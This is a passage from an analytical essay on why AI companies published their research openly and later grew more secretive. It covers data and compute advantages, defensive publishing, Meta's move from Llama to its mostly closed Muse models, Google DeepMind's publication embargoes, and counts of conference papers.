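Giving away a tool makes sense only if the company keeps something that competitors can't easily get. TensorFlow's code contained none of the data Google had collected from its users. Search Engine Roundtable thought that reading the code to learn how Google ranks web pages was probably a waste of time. Google also held back some of the engineering at first. Its announcement described a system that could run across thousands of computers, but Stone lists support for training on several machines at once among the features added to the public version in its first year.

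In *The rise of corporate science in AI*, Hartmann and Henkel (2020) ask why companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016, even though corporate science in general was declining. They argue that companies do and publish AI research because their data lets them benefit most when the field advances. A learning algorithm is of little use without examples to learn from. In 2020 people sent about 100 billion messages a day on WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, and no university had anything similar.

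The argument gives companies a positive reason to publish. Suppose a paper leads a university group to find a better way of recommending videos. The group can test its improvement on a small public dataset, but Google can use it on YouTube the following month. Google would probably earn more from the improvement than anyone else, even if it did none of the follow-up work. Hartmann is more cautious in *Profiting from Artificial Intelligence*. He treats data as only part of the explanation for the rise in corporate research, and finds that whether data gives a company an advantage depends on what it sells.

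Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm’s creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, add that a company also needs the skill to adapt a general algorithm to a particular product. To test whether companies benefit from the work their papers inspire, they examined 5,835 AI papers that 86 companies published between 2006 and 2016, the later papers that cited them, and the patents that cited those later papers. As a paper attracted more follow-up research, both the original company and outsiders applied for related patents at a higher rate, and the relationship was stronger for the original company. The same was true when the follow-up research stayed close to the original idea.

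These are correlations, and a stronger one doesn't mean the company ended up with more patents than outsiders did. The publishing companies made only 146 such patent applications, or about one for every 40 papers. The study also counted only follow-up papers in leading AI journals and conferences, so it missed work that applied the methods in other fields.

Smaller companies protect their data as well. Chapados, of the business-software company ServiceNow, told The Logic that the company replaces its own datasets with public ones when it publishes research on technology it is building into products. Readers can then check the method without seeing the data that makes it valuable to ServiceNow.

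Computing power can protect a company in the same way. Companies own most of the world's large data centers, so during the open decade they could publish methods that few universities or start-ups could use at full scale. This protection became stronger as models grew. Large language models learn mostly from text that many companies can collect from the web, so training them depends less on private data than recommending videos did, and more on computing power.

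However, data and computers don't protect one large company from another. Facebook had plenty of both and could use whatever Google published. A start-up can also rent or borrow computers, as OpenAI did when it trained its language models on Microsoft's. Hartmann and Henkel's argument therefore better explains why Google didn't worry about universities than why it didn't worry about Facebook.

### Publishing to stop someone else's patent

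Merck published its gene sequences to keep others from patenting them, a practice economists call defensive publishing. This costs much less than applying for patents in every country where a company does business. It also avoids one risk of using a method secretly, which is that a competitor may invent the same thing, patent it and demand a fee.

Rotolo and colleagues describe other ways to use publication in a patent race. A company that is behind can publish part of the answer. Its rival then has to invent something beyond what was published to get a patent. This gives the slower company time to catch up, but it risks helping the rival too. A company that is ahead may publish to show how far ahead it is, hoping that others will give up. A company that already has a patent can publish the obvious extensions of its invention so that competitors can't surround it with patents of their own.

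Most research on defensive publishing is theory and models, and Rotolo and colleagues found that scholars have tested it with data less than any other incentive to publish. Defensive publishing is a plausible motive for AI companies, since many of them used similar methods and any of them could have been sued. But a company can prevent others from patenting a method by publishing a plain technical description. It doesn't have to release working code, present the results at a conference or let its researchers choose their topics.

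Companies also used patents alongside papers. Google held patents on MapReduce and on parts of the transformer, and published both. In 2013 it promised not to sue open-source developers over some of its MapReduce patents unless they sued first, which suggests it wanted the patents mainly for protection. The Apache license similarly gives users permission under any patents that cover the contributors' code, but withdraws it from anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. According to Jee and Sohn, IBM published a great deal of AI research while building a large collection of AI patents and keeping the key knowledge behind its Watson system secret.

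Start-ups also cite protection as a reason to patent. The search company You.com applied for a patent on using large language models in search. Its founder, Richard Socher, told The Logic that part of him finds patents "kind of silly", but that they can head off lawsuits from competitors and bring in license fees.

### Tools, weights and papers

Business strategy explains well why companies release free tools. A tool is ready to use, so it can quickly become a standard and bring in customers for the products the company sells with it. Strategy also explains some releases of model weights, such as Meta's Llama, because customers who can run a good free model have less reason to pay for a rival's.

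Releasing weights seems to bring a company less influence than releasing tools. On Hugging Face, 1% of the models account for 99% of the downloads, according to research that Linåker and colleagues review. Users gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one, and they tend to ask for documentation and support more than they contribute improvements. A company that releases weights can still push prices down, but it can't count on the steady outside help that TensorFlow received.

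Strategy explains papers less well, because customers can't run a paper. A paper lowers prices only after other people have turned it into products. It may also lower the price of the company's own product, as IBM's documentation did. Many of the papers from these years had no obvious connection to anything a rival was selling. When Google published the transformer in 2017, there was hardly any market for large language models to undercut. The remaining benefits, such as follow-up research and protection against patents, are slow and hard to predict.

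There is also a risk of reading a strategy into decisions that people made for other reasons. Spolsky explains why opening its browser's code made business sense for Netscape, but says it is more likely that the company's managers didn't understand the technology and went along with what the developers wanted. Something similar could have happened at Google. Dean, an engineer and researcher, writes on his profile page, *Jeffrey Dean*, that he made the case for releasing TensorFlow. Managers may have agreed because the plan was good for business, or because it was cheap and their best engineers wanted it.

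The strategy works only for a company that profits from something other than the method it gives away. Google and Meta sell advertising, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so all five can gain when AI software gets cheaper. Meeting this condition evidently isn't enough to make a company publish, since Apple sells devices but kept its research secret until it had trouble hiring.

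OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet the condition, because they mainly sell access to their models. In the worked example, G is close to zero for a company with no separate product to sell, so giving away a valuable method would reduce its income. OpenAI could still release the weights of a model weaker than its best, as it did in August 2025, and use that model to attract developers who might later pay for a stronger one. But strategy can't explain why OpenAI published its research in its first years, when it was a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

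A company can also meet the condition for one method but not for another. Google gave away TensorFlow but kept the details of its search ranking secret, because search was the product that brought in advertising revenue. Google now also sells access to its Gemini models, so a paper on how to train a better language model could help competitors take its customers.

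## Meta's stated case for open research

Meta's leaders spent more than a decade explaining why they favored openness, whereas outsiders usually have to guess why a company gives its research away. In 2025 and 2026 Meta tightened its control over papers, closed its best models and later opened some weaker ones, so we can compare its stated reasons with its conduct.

### Yann LeCun's reasons

LeCun has said in later interviews that he set three conditions before joining Facebook in 2013. He would stay in New York, keep his job at New York University and publish the laboratory's work. By his account, Zuckerberg agreed easily because Facebook already gave away much of its software. The laboratory became known as Facebook AI Research (FAIR). On its fifth anniversary, in 2018, its leaders described their purpose as advancing AI through open research for the benefit of all. In a tenth-anniversary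 post in 2023, Meta credited open research for the laboratory's progress.

LeCun's main argument was that open research would bring faster progress. Nobody knew how to build a machine that learns about the world as a child does, and he doubted that any one company had enough good ideas to work it out alone. He also thought, as Hertzmann does, that outside criticism improves research. In a May 2024 argument with Elon Musk on X, he wrote that research doesn't count as science unless the researchers publish enough detail for others to reproduce it. He also argued that good researchers wouldn't join a secretive laboratory, as Apple had found.

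LeCun also thought openness did very little harm to Meta's business. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that Meta earned its money from advertising and business customers and already had a huge number of users, so it wasn't hurt when others built products on its models. He said Meta could buy any of those products that proved useful and use the improvements outsiders made to the models.

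The scientific arguments mainly support publishing methods. A university group can build on FAIR's ideas only if it can read about them, and reviewers can't tell from a model's weights how a team trained it. The commercial argument also supports releasing weights, but it holds only while Meta sells neither the model nor access to it.

### What Facebook gained from PyTorch

FAIR's best evidence that openness could benefit the company was PyTorch, which it released in January 2017. After most researchers switched to it, Facebook could run other laboratories' code with little rewriting and hire people who already knew its tools. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that the industry's best developers were using the same tools as Meta's own staff. He added that Meta, unlike some competitors, had no cloud business that would give it a reason to keep such software to itself.

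Meta also gave up some control of PyTorch in September 2022, when it moved the project to a foundation whose governing board included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. That made it safer for those companies to pay engineers to improve PyTorch, since Meta could no longer change the project's rules on its own.

The benefits have continued. In October 2026 Meta's PyTorch team wrote new kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip, for one of the company's models. The team reported in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the new kernels ran 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast on an Nvidia chip as kernels written specifically for Nvidia's hardware. The same code worked on AMD's chips. A company that can switch chip makers has a better chance of negotiating lower chip prices.

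But PyTorch is a tool, and its success doesn't show that Facebook would have gained by giving away a method or a model that customers would pay for.

### From papers to weights

In May 2022 Meta published nearly the full training recipe for OPT, a family of large language models meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. It released the training code and the engineers' logbook, which recorded crashes and fixes as they happened. Researchers could apply for the weights of the largest version.

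Llama followed in February 2023. Over the next two years Meta made the weights easier to get, but what it disclosed about training varied a good deal from one version to the next. (A token, the unit in which engineers count training text, is a word or part of a word.)

| Release | What Meta disclosed about training | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, February 2023 | Each data source and its share, including 67% from the web archive Common Crawl; up to 1.4 trillion tokens; the main settings; 2,048 chips for about 21 days for the largest model | The prepared dataset |
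| Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 trillion tokens; a detailed account of fine-tuning with more than a million human judgments | The data sources and their shares |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | About 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% math and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages; up to 16,000 chips; experiments used to choose the model's size | The names of most data sources |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | A blog post and a model card, a short document on a model's design, uses and test results | A full technical paper at launch |

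The first Llama paper described its training data in enough detail for others to imitate it. By April 2023 the start-up Together and its partners had used the paper to build RedPajama, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens modeled on Meta's. Nobody could do the same for Llama 2, because Meta no longer named its data sources. Meta had competitive and legal reasons to disclose less, since a group of authors had sued it over Llama's training data in July 2023, the month it released Llama 2.

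The Llama 3 paper again described the engineering in detail. It reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, which is useful to anyone planning a run of that size. Meta thus kept describing much of its engineering for a year and a half after releasing weights in 2023, though it said less about the data.

At first Meta gave Llama's weights only to researchers who applied, but someone leaked them online about a week later. Anyone could download Llama 2, and most companies could use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which applied to the largest technology companies and few others. The license also barred people from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models. Both terms make sense for a company that wants start-ups, but not large rivals, to use its model, though neither serves open science.

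### The July 2024 letter

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published in July 2024 with Llama 3.1. Like LeCun, he compared AI models with operating systems. Companies once sold closed versions of Unix, but Linux, the free alternative, eventually replaced most of them.

Zuckerberg's main commercial worry was dependence on a competitor. Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software. He called his experience of building on Apple's closed platform a "major reason" for wanting open AI (Shibu 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*). The worry had some basis, since in early 2022 Meta's finance chief estimated that Apple's new limits on tracking iPhone users would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year. If releasing Llama cut the chance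 of a similar annual loss by even five percentage points, it would be worth $500 million a year.

Meta could have avoided this dependence by building a good model and keeping it private, but Zuckerberg argued that Llama had to become a standard. In his view, a model that only Meta used would attract no outside tools, no chips designed to run it well and no independent improvements, so it would fall behind as the closed versions of Unix had. The comparison with Linux is only partly convincing, because programmers can read Linux's source code and repair one piece at a time, but nobody can repair a model's weights that way. Most outside improvements to Llama were fine-tuned versions and faster ways to run it, and these didn't make the next Llama much better.

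Zuckerberg also gave two reasons why releasing Llama did Meta little harm. He wrote that AI was so competitive that releasing any one model didn't give away a massive advantage over the next best. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so Meta could give Llama away without losing revenue, which OpenAI could not do with its models.

Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because the weights fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies are easy to steal from. If he was right, closing a model does little to stop a hostile government. But it still stops commercial competitors, who can't easily use stolen weights in a public product, so a company could accept his argument and still close its models for business reasons.

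The letter was about models. Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta made, and that he would hold a model back if its abilities changed in a way that made releasing it irresponsible.

### The retreat in 2025

Developers who downloaded Llama 4 in April 2025 found that it behaved differently from the version Meta had entered on LMArena, a popular public ranking, and the released version turned out to rank far lower. Critics also alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions for different tests. The episode supports his argument about outside checking, since having the weights helped people catch the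 discrepancy.

Zuckerberg has called this period the scariest moment, as 龙 reports in *扎克伯格谈Muse* ("Zuckerberg talks about Muse"). He had thought Meta was on track, but it wasn't. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer, and Meta began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

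On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence," his term for AI that surpasses human ability and works for each individual. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety risks. On a call with investors the same day, he said his thinking hadn't really changed, since Meta had always released some models and kept others. As a second reason for caution, he said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

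In October 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had added a stricter review before FAIR's researchers could publish, and that LeCun had told colleagues he might resign as FAIR's chief scientist. Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

The publication review was probably only one of LeCun's reasons. He had argued for years that large language models wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was now spending most of its AI money on them. His new company works on systems that learn about the physical world. But he also describes a disagreement with Meta about openness. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he proposed that countries jointly train an open model, exchanging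 parameters so that none would have to hand over its data. He said he had tried to get Meta's leaders to play an important role, but that it "didn't quite fly".

### The Muse models

Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, as a closed model in April 2026. The company also withheld its architecture and code, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz (2026). Selected partners could try it in a private preview, which Fortune (2026) said made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold.

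Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release open versions later. Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to check first that the open versions wouldn't add new safety risks. The later releases roughly followed that plan.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed | Quartz |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch | Futurum Group |
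| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Open | The Next Web |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch | Constantin |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder | Closed | The Next Web |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Open | PyTorch |

Meta released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The model has 30 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a personal computer. Engineers made it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, in this case Muse Spark.

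According to Meta's PyTorch team, Muse Spark Open is the promised open version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and it is built on the same base model as 1.3. Earlier news reports left this unclear. Meta launched 1.2 with closed weights and promised to open them only five days later, the analyst firm Futurum Group noted in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. In early September Meta still planned to open them but hadn't decided about 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October, The Next Web's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) treated Muse Spark Open as a different model from 1.2.

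Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run it. The license is free for many developers but has some commercial limits. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones. Meta released the weights and code for running and fine-tuning the model, but the announcement doesn't explain how Meta trained it, so the release doesn't amount to a published method.

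Meta did not release Muse Wonder's weights. Three days before Muse Spark Open came out, the company still hadn't said whether it would release them, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Wang then said that Meta would generally not open its most powerful models, "because of both safety and capabilities". He added that Meta intended to keep opening good models over time, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026) ("Meta releases an open AI model but keeps its strongest technology closed").

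Muse Wonder's launch also does not look like the publication of a method. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, describes a model card with test results and safety ratings, and a promise of a full safety report. Meta said Muse Wonder built on training methods introduced with Muse Spark, whose architecture Meta had withheld.

### Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg explained Meta's return to open models in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on August 10 along with Muse Glimmer. He argued that the greatest danger from superintelligence is that a few people or institutions will control it. Courts, he wrote, would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. He reasoned the same way about business and computer security, and concluded that the safest course is to spread the technology widely enough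 that people can check one another.

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". In a podcast interview in September, he again called it "quite dangerous" to train more advanced models and not release them. The Next Web described Wang's policy, announced five weeks later, as close to the opposite. That description overstates the difference, because Zuckerberg was talking about models that a laboratory offers to nobody, while Wang was talking about weights. Meta can keep Muse Wonder's weights without creating the scenario Zuckerberg described, since anyone who can use the model through Meta's service has some access to it.

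Zuckerberg's argument still fits open weights better than it fits Muse Wonder. A company that holds the only copy of a model decides who may use it and at what price, and it can change those terms later. Zuckerberg complained about this kind of dependence on Apple. He partly answers the objection by saying that several laboratories with different values can check one another and that Meta will offer its models cheaply or for free. Competition between closed services does protect users from a single monopolist, but it leaves them dependent on a handful of companies, which he also warned against.

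Zuckerberg also wrote in the essay that competitors copy innovations "within months", and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had cited the same fierce competition to argue that releasing a model gave away little. These positions are in tension, but they can both be true if each month of lead has become more valuable since then.

Suppose a method would give Meta a five-month lead if it stayed secret, but only a two-month lead if Meta published it. Publishing would then shorten the lead by three months. In 2017, when there was hardly a market for language models, three months were worth almost nothing. If a month's lead is now worth $100 million, an invented but modest figure for this industry, publishing the same paper would cost Meta $300 million, far more than the $3.9 million to $8.4 million a year it might save on the pay of 100 researchers by letting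 them publish.

Secrecy protects a method less if rivals can copy it without the paper. They can hire Meta's staff or learn from its models' output. Zuckerberg defended the second practice, distillation, in the essay on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Chan (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American models. If rivals mostly copy in these ways, keeping a method secret delays them only briefly, and publishing it gives away little. Zuckerberg didn't say how rivals copy, so the essay doesn't settle whether Meta should publish.

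He raised the two-month advantage to persuade the government not to delay American models while Chinese ones improved. He also wanted American open models to win users from Chinese ones. He promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models", but not that it would explain how it trains them. He proposed early technical access only for the government, which would receive unfinished versions of new models so it could protect important computer systems.

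### Belief or market position

Either belief or market position could explain Meta's openness during FAIR's first decade. LeCun wanted to publish, and Facebook needed researchers and sold nothing that the papers could undercut. Both explanations also fit the early Llama releases, since Meta was behind OpenAI, had no model business to protect and stood to gain if models became cheap.

Meta's conduct in 2025 and early 2026 doesn't fit a simple version of the market explanation, in which companies open their models when they are behind. After Llama 4, Meta was further behind than before, yet it became more cautious about releasing weights and stricter about papers. It then kept Muse Spark closed even though, according to Quartz, an executive admitted that the model trailed rival products in some areas.

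Whether Meta plans to charge for its models is a better guide. It was preparing to offer paid access when it launched Muse Spark, and it later sold version 1.1 at low prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that advertising revenue can subsidize those prices. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter had said that openness cost Meta little, partly because selling access wasn't its business model. That was no longer true, so the letter predicts the change fairly well.

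The October release fits the same pattern. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 71 days after launching it, slightly longer than the two months that Zuckerberg considered so valuable. By then Meta had already replaced the model twice, with 1.3 and Muse Wonder. But the delay may simply reflect the time needed for the extra safety training. Meta also shared the base model of 1.3, which a company interested only in protecting its lead would not have needed to do.

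Meta's own explanation is that openness is good but becomes riskier as models improve. Zuckerberg had said in April 2024 that he might hold a dangerous model back, so this is more than an excuse invented afterward. Meta also has a specific reason to keep Muse Wonder closed. Riley reports that Meta couldn't rule out that the stronger version, without safeguards, would reach the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. Some of those safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Meta can run them on its own service, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

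Zuckerberg also seems sincere in his concern about concentrated power. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg*, that he worried more about centralization than about any specific risk others raise. But that makes it harder to explain the decision about Muse Wonder by safety alone. If centralization is the greater danger, he should be willing to accept some risk of misuse to avoid it, but he wasn't willing to do so with his company's best model. Wang's reference to "capabilities" does little to clarify the reason, since he may have meant that stronger models are more dangerous or that they are worth more.

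Safety is a weaker explanation for the secrecy about methods, because a description of Muse Spark's architecture is much harder to misuse than a downloaded model. Other large laboratories are best placed to use such a description, and they already have their own models. Meta did keep publishing in areas where it had less to lose. In November 2025, weeks after the reports of stricter review at FAIR, it released SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines objects in images and video, with the weights, code and a paper on how it works.

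## The view that openness lasted only while it was cheap

Meta became stricter about papers as it prepared to charge for its models. Executives and researchers at other companies described a similar change to Hemmadi in 2024. These changes support a simple view of the open decade, in which the laboratories published their methods while the methods earned almost nothing and stopped once they could sell the results. On this view, hiring, strategy and belief in open science may all have been real reasons to publish, but none was strong enough to make a company give away something valuable.

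The best evidence for this view is the timing. The large laboratories published freely while they sold hardly any access to AI models, then cut back within months of ChatGPT's release. Before that, You.com's founder Richard Socher told Hemmadi, "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". ChatGPT showed how much money a company could make by selling access to a model rather than publishing how it worked.

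Companies also decided what to withhold based on its commercial value. Anthropic said in early 2024 that it would still publish all its safety research but would hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). ServiceNow became less likely to publish on technology it was building into products. If they had simply lost faith in open science, they would have published less of everything.

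If companies had published mainly to attract researchers, they should have published more after ChatGPT, when they competed even harder to hire them. Instead, Albergotti reports, the top companies asked employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop writing papers. When he asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, he writes, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy".

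### The transformer in 2017 and a training method in 2026

The table applies the decision rule to Google's transformer paper and to an equally important training method that a frontier lab might discover in 2026. All the figures are invented. The expected loss is the product of the three rows about lead time and rivals.

| | Transformer, 2017 | Training method, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | $2 million | $10 million |
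| Reputation | $1 million | $5 million |
| Outside improvements | $5 million | $10 million |
| Sales of complements | $1 million | $5 million |
| **Total gain** | **$9 million** | **$30 million** |
| Months of lead lost | 12 | 3 |
| Value of a month's lead | $0.5 million | $100 million |
| Chance that rivals would not have found it soon | 50% | 40% |
| **Expected loss** | **$3 million** | **$120 million** |

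In 2017 no Google product depended on the transformer. The estimate of half a million dollars a month allows for some benefit to translation, the main task the researchers tested it on. The 12-month figure is based on assumptions that the secret would have held for 18 months without publication and that a rival would need 6 months to catch up after reading the paper. In 2026 more laboratories are working on the same problems and researchers change jobs more often, so the assumptions are that the secret would hold for only 5 months and a rival would need 2 to catch up. A company that sells $2 billion of AI services a month would reach the $100 million figure if the method added profit worth 5% of its sales.

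Google gains by publishing in 2017, and the frontier lab gains by withholding its method in 2026. The value of a month's lead is the only row that reverses either decision when swapped alone between the two years. If a month's lead had been worth as much in 2017 as in 2026, Google's expected loss from publishing would have been $600 million instead of $3 million, and it should have kept the transformer secret. At the 2017 value, the frontier lab's expected loss falls to $0.6 million, and it should publish. All the other rows changed in favor of publishing, since the gains more than tripled, secrets became shorter-lived and independent discovery became more likely. Even so, the frontier lab should withhold the method unless a month's lead is worth less than $25 million.

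Google's managers didn't know in 2017 what the transformer would be worth. Publishing it would have been a mistake only if they had thought it had more than about a 1% chance of becoming as valuable as the 2026 method. Jeff Dean's AI department at Google published nearly 500 studies between 2019 and early 2023, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. A 1% chance for each would mean about five discoveries as valuable as the transformer in four years, which seems too many. So it was reasonable to publish nearly everything, even though one of the papers turned out to be extraordinarily valuable to competitors.

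Even with hindsight, it isn't clear how much Google lost. As Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out, Google was late to profit from the transformer, and a lead is worth nothing while it goes unused. To hold its lead, Google would also have had to keep all eight authors, one of whom, Aidan Gomez, went on to co-found the AI company Cohere. Albergotti gives the older example of IBM, which conceived a simpler kind of computer processor, known as RISC, in 1975 but set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley learned of it five years later and developed it with government money, and practically every smartphone now contains a RISC processor.

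### From OpenAI's promise to DeepMind's embargo

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and promised to share any patents with the world. OpenAI (2015) linked this openness to its finances, saying that as a nonprofit with no need to earn a financial return, it could concentrate on benefiting people. Its funders had committed $1 billion. Fortune (2015) contrasted the new laboratory with corporate ones, which often published papers but let commercial interests guide their work.

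OpenAI had encouraged its researchers to publish but hadn't committed to it, and its founders privately expected it to become less open. OpenAI warned in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and in 2019 it at first held back the full weights of GPT-2. By 2022 the developers of large language models were keeping most of their weights and training code private but still described their methods in papers.

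Google changed its policy on papers in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. At a quarterly meeting, Dean told the research staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. Two people who knew about the meeting described it anonymously to The Washington Post, according to Slashdot. The reported policy set no fixed delay, so a team might wait only weeks or indefinitely, depending on whether and when its work became a product.

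In March 2023 OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety.

This created another reason for secrecy. A company gains less from outside improvements if the only teams able to improve a method at full scale are rivals that keep their work secret. One company's secrecy can therefore lead another to stop publishing, even if the value of a month's lead hasn't changed. In the worked example, Google should still publish in 2017 with no outside improvements ($4 million against $3 million), but losing those improvements could change the decision in a closer case.

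By February 2024 Google had shared little about how its most advanced models, the Gemini family, worked, and OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work, according to Albergotti. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The aim was to keep competitors from benefiting from the research, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

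DeepMind's reply and its embargo are easy to reconcile. In the 2026 example, the method would have stayed secret for only five months. A company that waits six months to publish therefore loses none of its lead and still gets some of the benefits of the paper, although the authors may lose credit if a rival publishes first. An embargo works less well when the method would have stayed secret for longer. If it would have stayed secret for a year, and rivals needed two months to catch up after publication, a company that published after six months would lose four months of lead, worth $160 million at the same values. It would do better to lengthen the delay or refuse permission, which may be why DeepMind reportedly made its review tougher as well.

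The scientists also said DeepMind had held back research that showed Google's models performing worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, Sherwood News reports. Lead time doesn't explain these decisions, because neither kind of paper would show a competitor how to build a better model. Google may have wanted to avoid embarrassment in the first case and a public quarrel in the second. A paper can harm a company's reputation as well as improve it, so in the decision rule, reputation sometimes counts against publishing.

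Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, which makes AI tools for scientists, called DeepMind's decision the end of an era. She doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules. But the reported embargo applied to generative AI, the technology behind Google's chatbot, so AlphaFold isn't a very good example of what it would delay.

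In January 2026 Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* still described companies keeping private research they might once have shared, and blamed them for slowing the exchange of ideas. Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere's research arm, gave a rough measure of how much secrecy delays rivals when she told Hemmadi in 2024 that open models were further behind closed ones with images and sound than with text. Laboratories had developed text models while they were still publishing, but models that combine text with other media came out after the laboratories had become more secretive. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the newer models may also have been harder or more expensive to copy.

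### What the counts show

Coakley and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. For each paper that reported experiments, the model checked for seven items that help another team repeat the work: code, public data, how the data was split into training and test sets, an outline of the algorithm, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings.

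| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at the conferences | 1,206 | 12,026 |
| Experimental papers with at least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| Experimental papers with both code and public data | 11% | 64% |

Meanwhile, industry's share of these papers has fallen from its 2018–2021 peak. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, which counts funding acknowledgments in papers from ten conferences, shows a similar decline, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

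Companies may be publishing fewer papers, and better documented ones, because they are withholding their most valuable methods. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, by people with academic backgrounds who follow academic standards. Suppose a company writes 60 papers on minor topics, half of them well documented, and 40 on valuable methods, a tenth of them well documented. Overall, 34% of its papers are well documented. If it stops publishing the valuable ones, the figure rises to 50%, even though the company has become more secretive.

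However, the counts are weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline. The industry-funded share fell between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022, after the conferences had chosen that year's papers. Companies may have begun to see commercial value in language models earlier, perhaps after OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* also mentions pressure on companies to cut costs and the pandemic, which encouraged faster ways of publishing.

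A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers either. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of 82%, so companies published fewer papers in 2024 only if their share fell by more than about 45%. Coakley and colleagues write that companies are publishing fewer papers, but their chart shows percentages, which could also fall if universities increased their output faster.

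Conference counts also miss much of what companies publish. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own website, and Meta posted its first Llama paper online without presenting it at a conference. The funding count omits companies that authors forgot to acknowledge. These omissions make companies look more secretive than they are, but the counts can also make them look more open, because a paper is counted even if it leaves out the important details. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI told Albergotti that large technology companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

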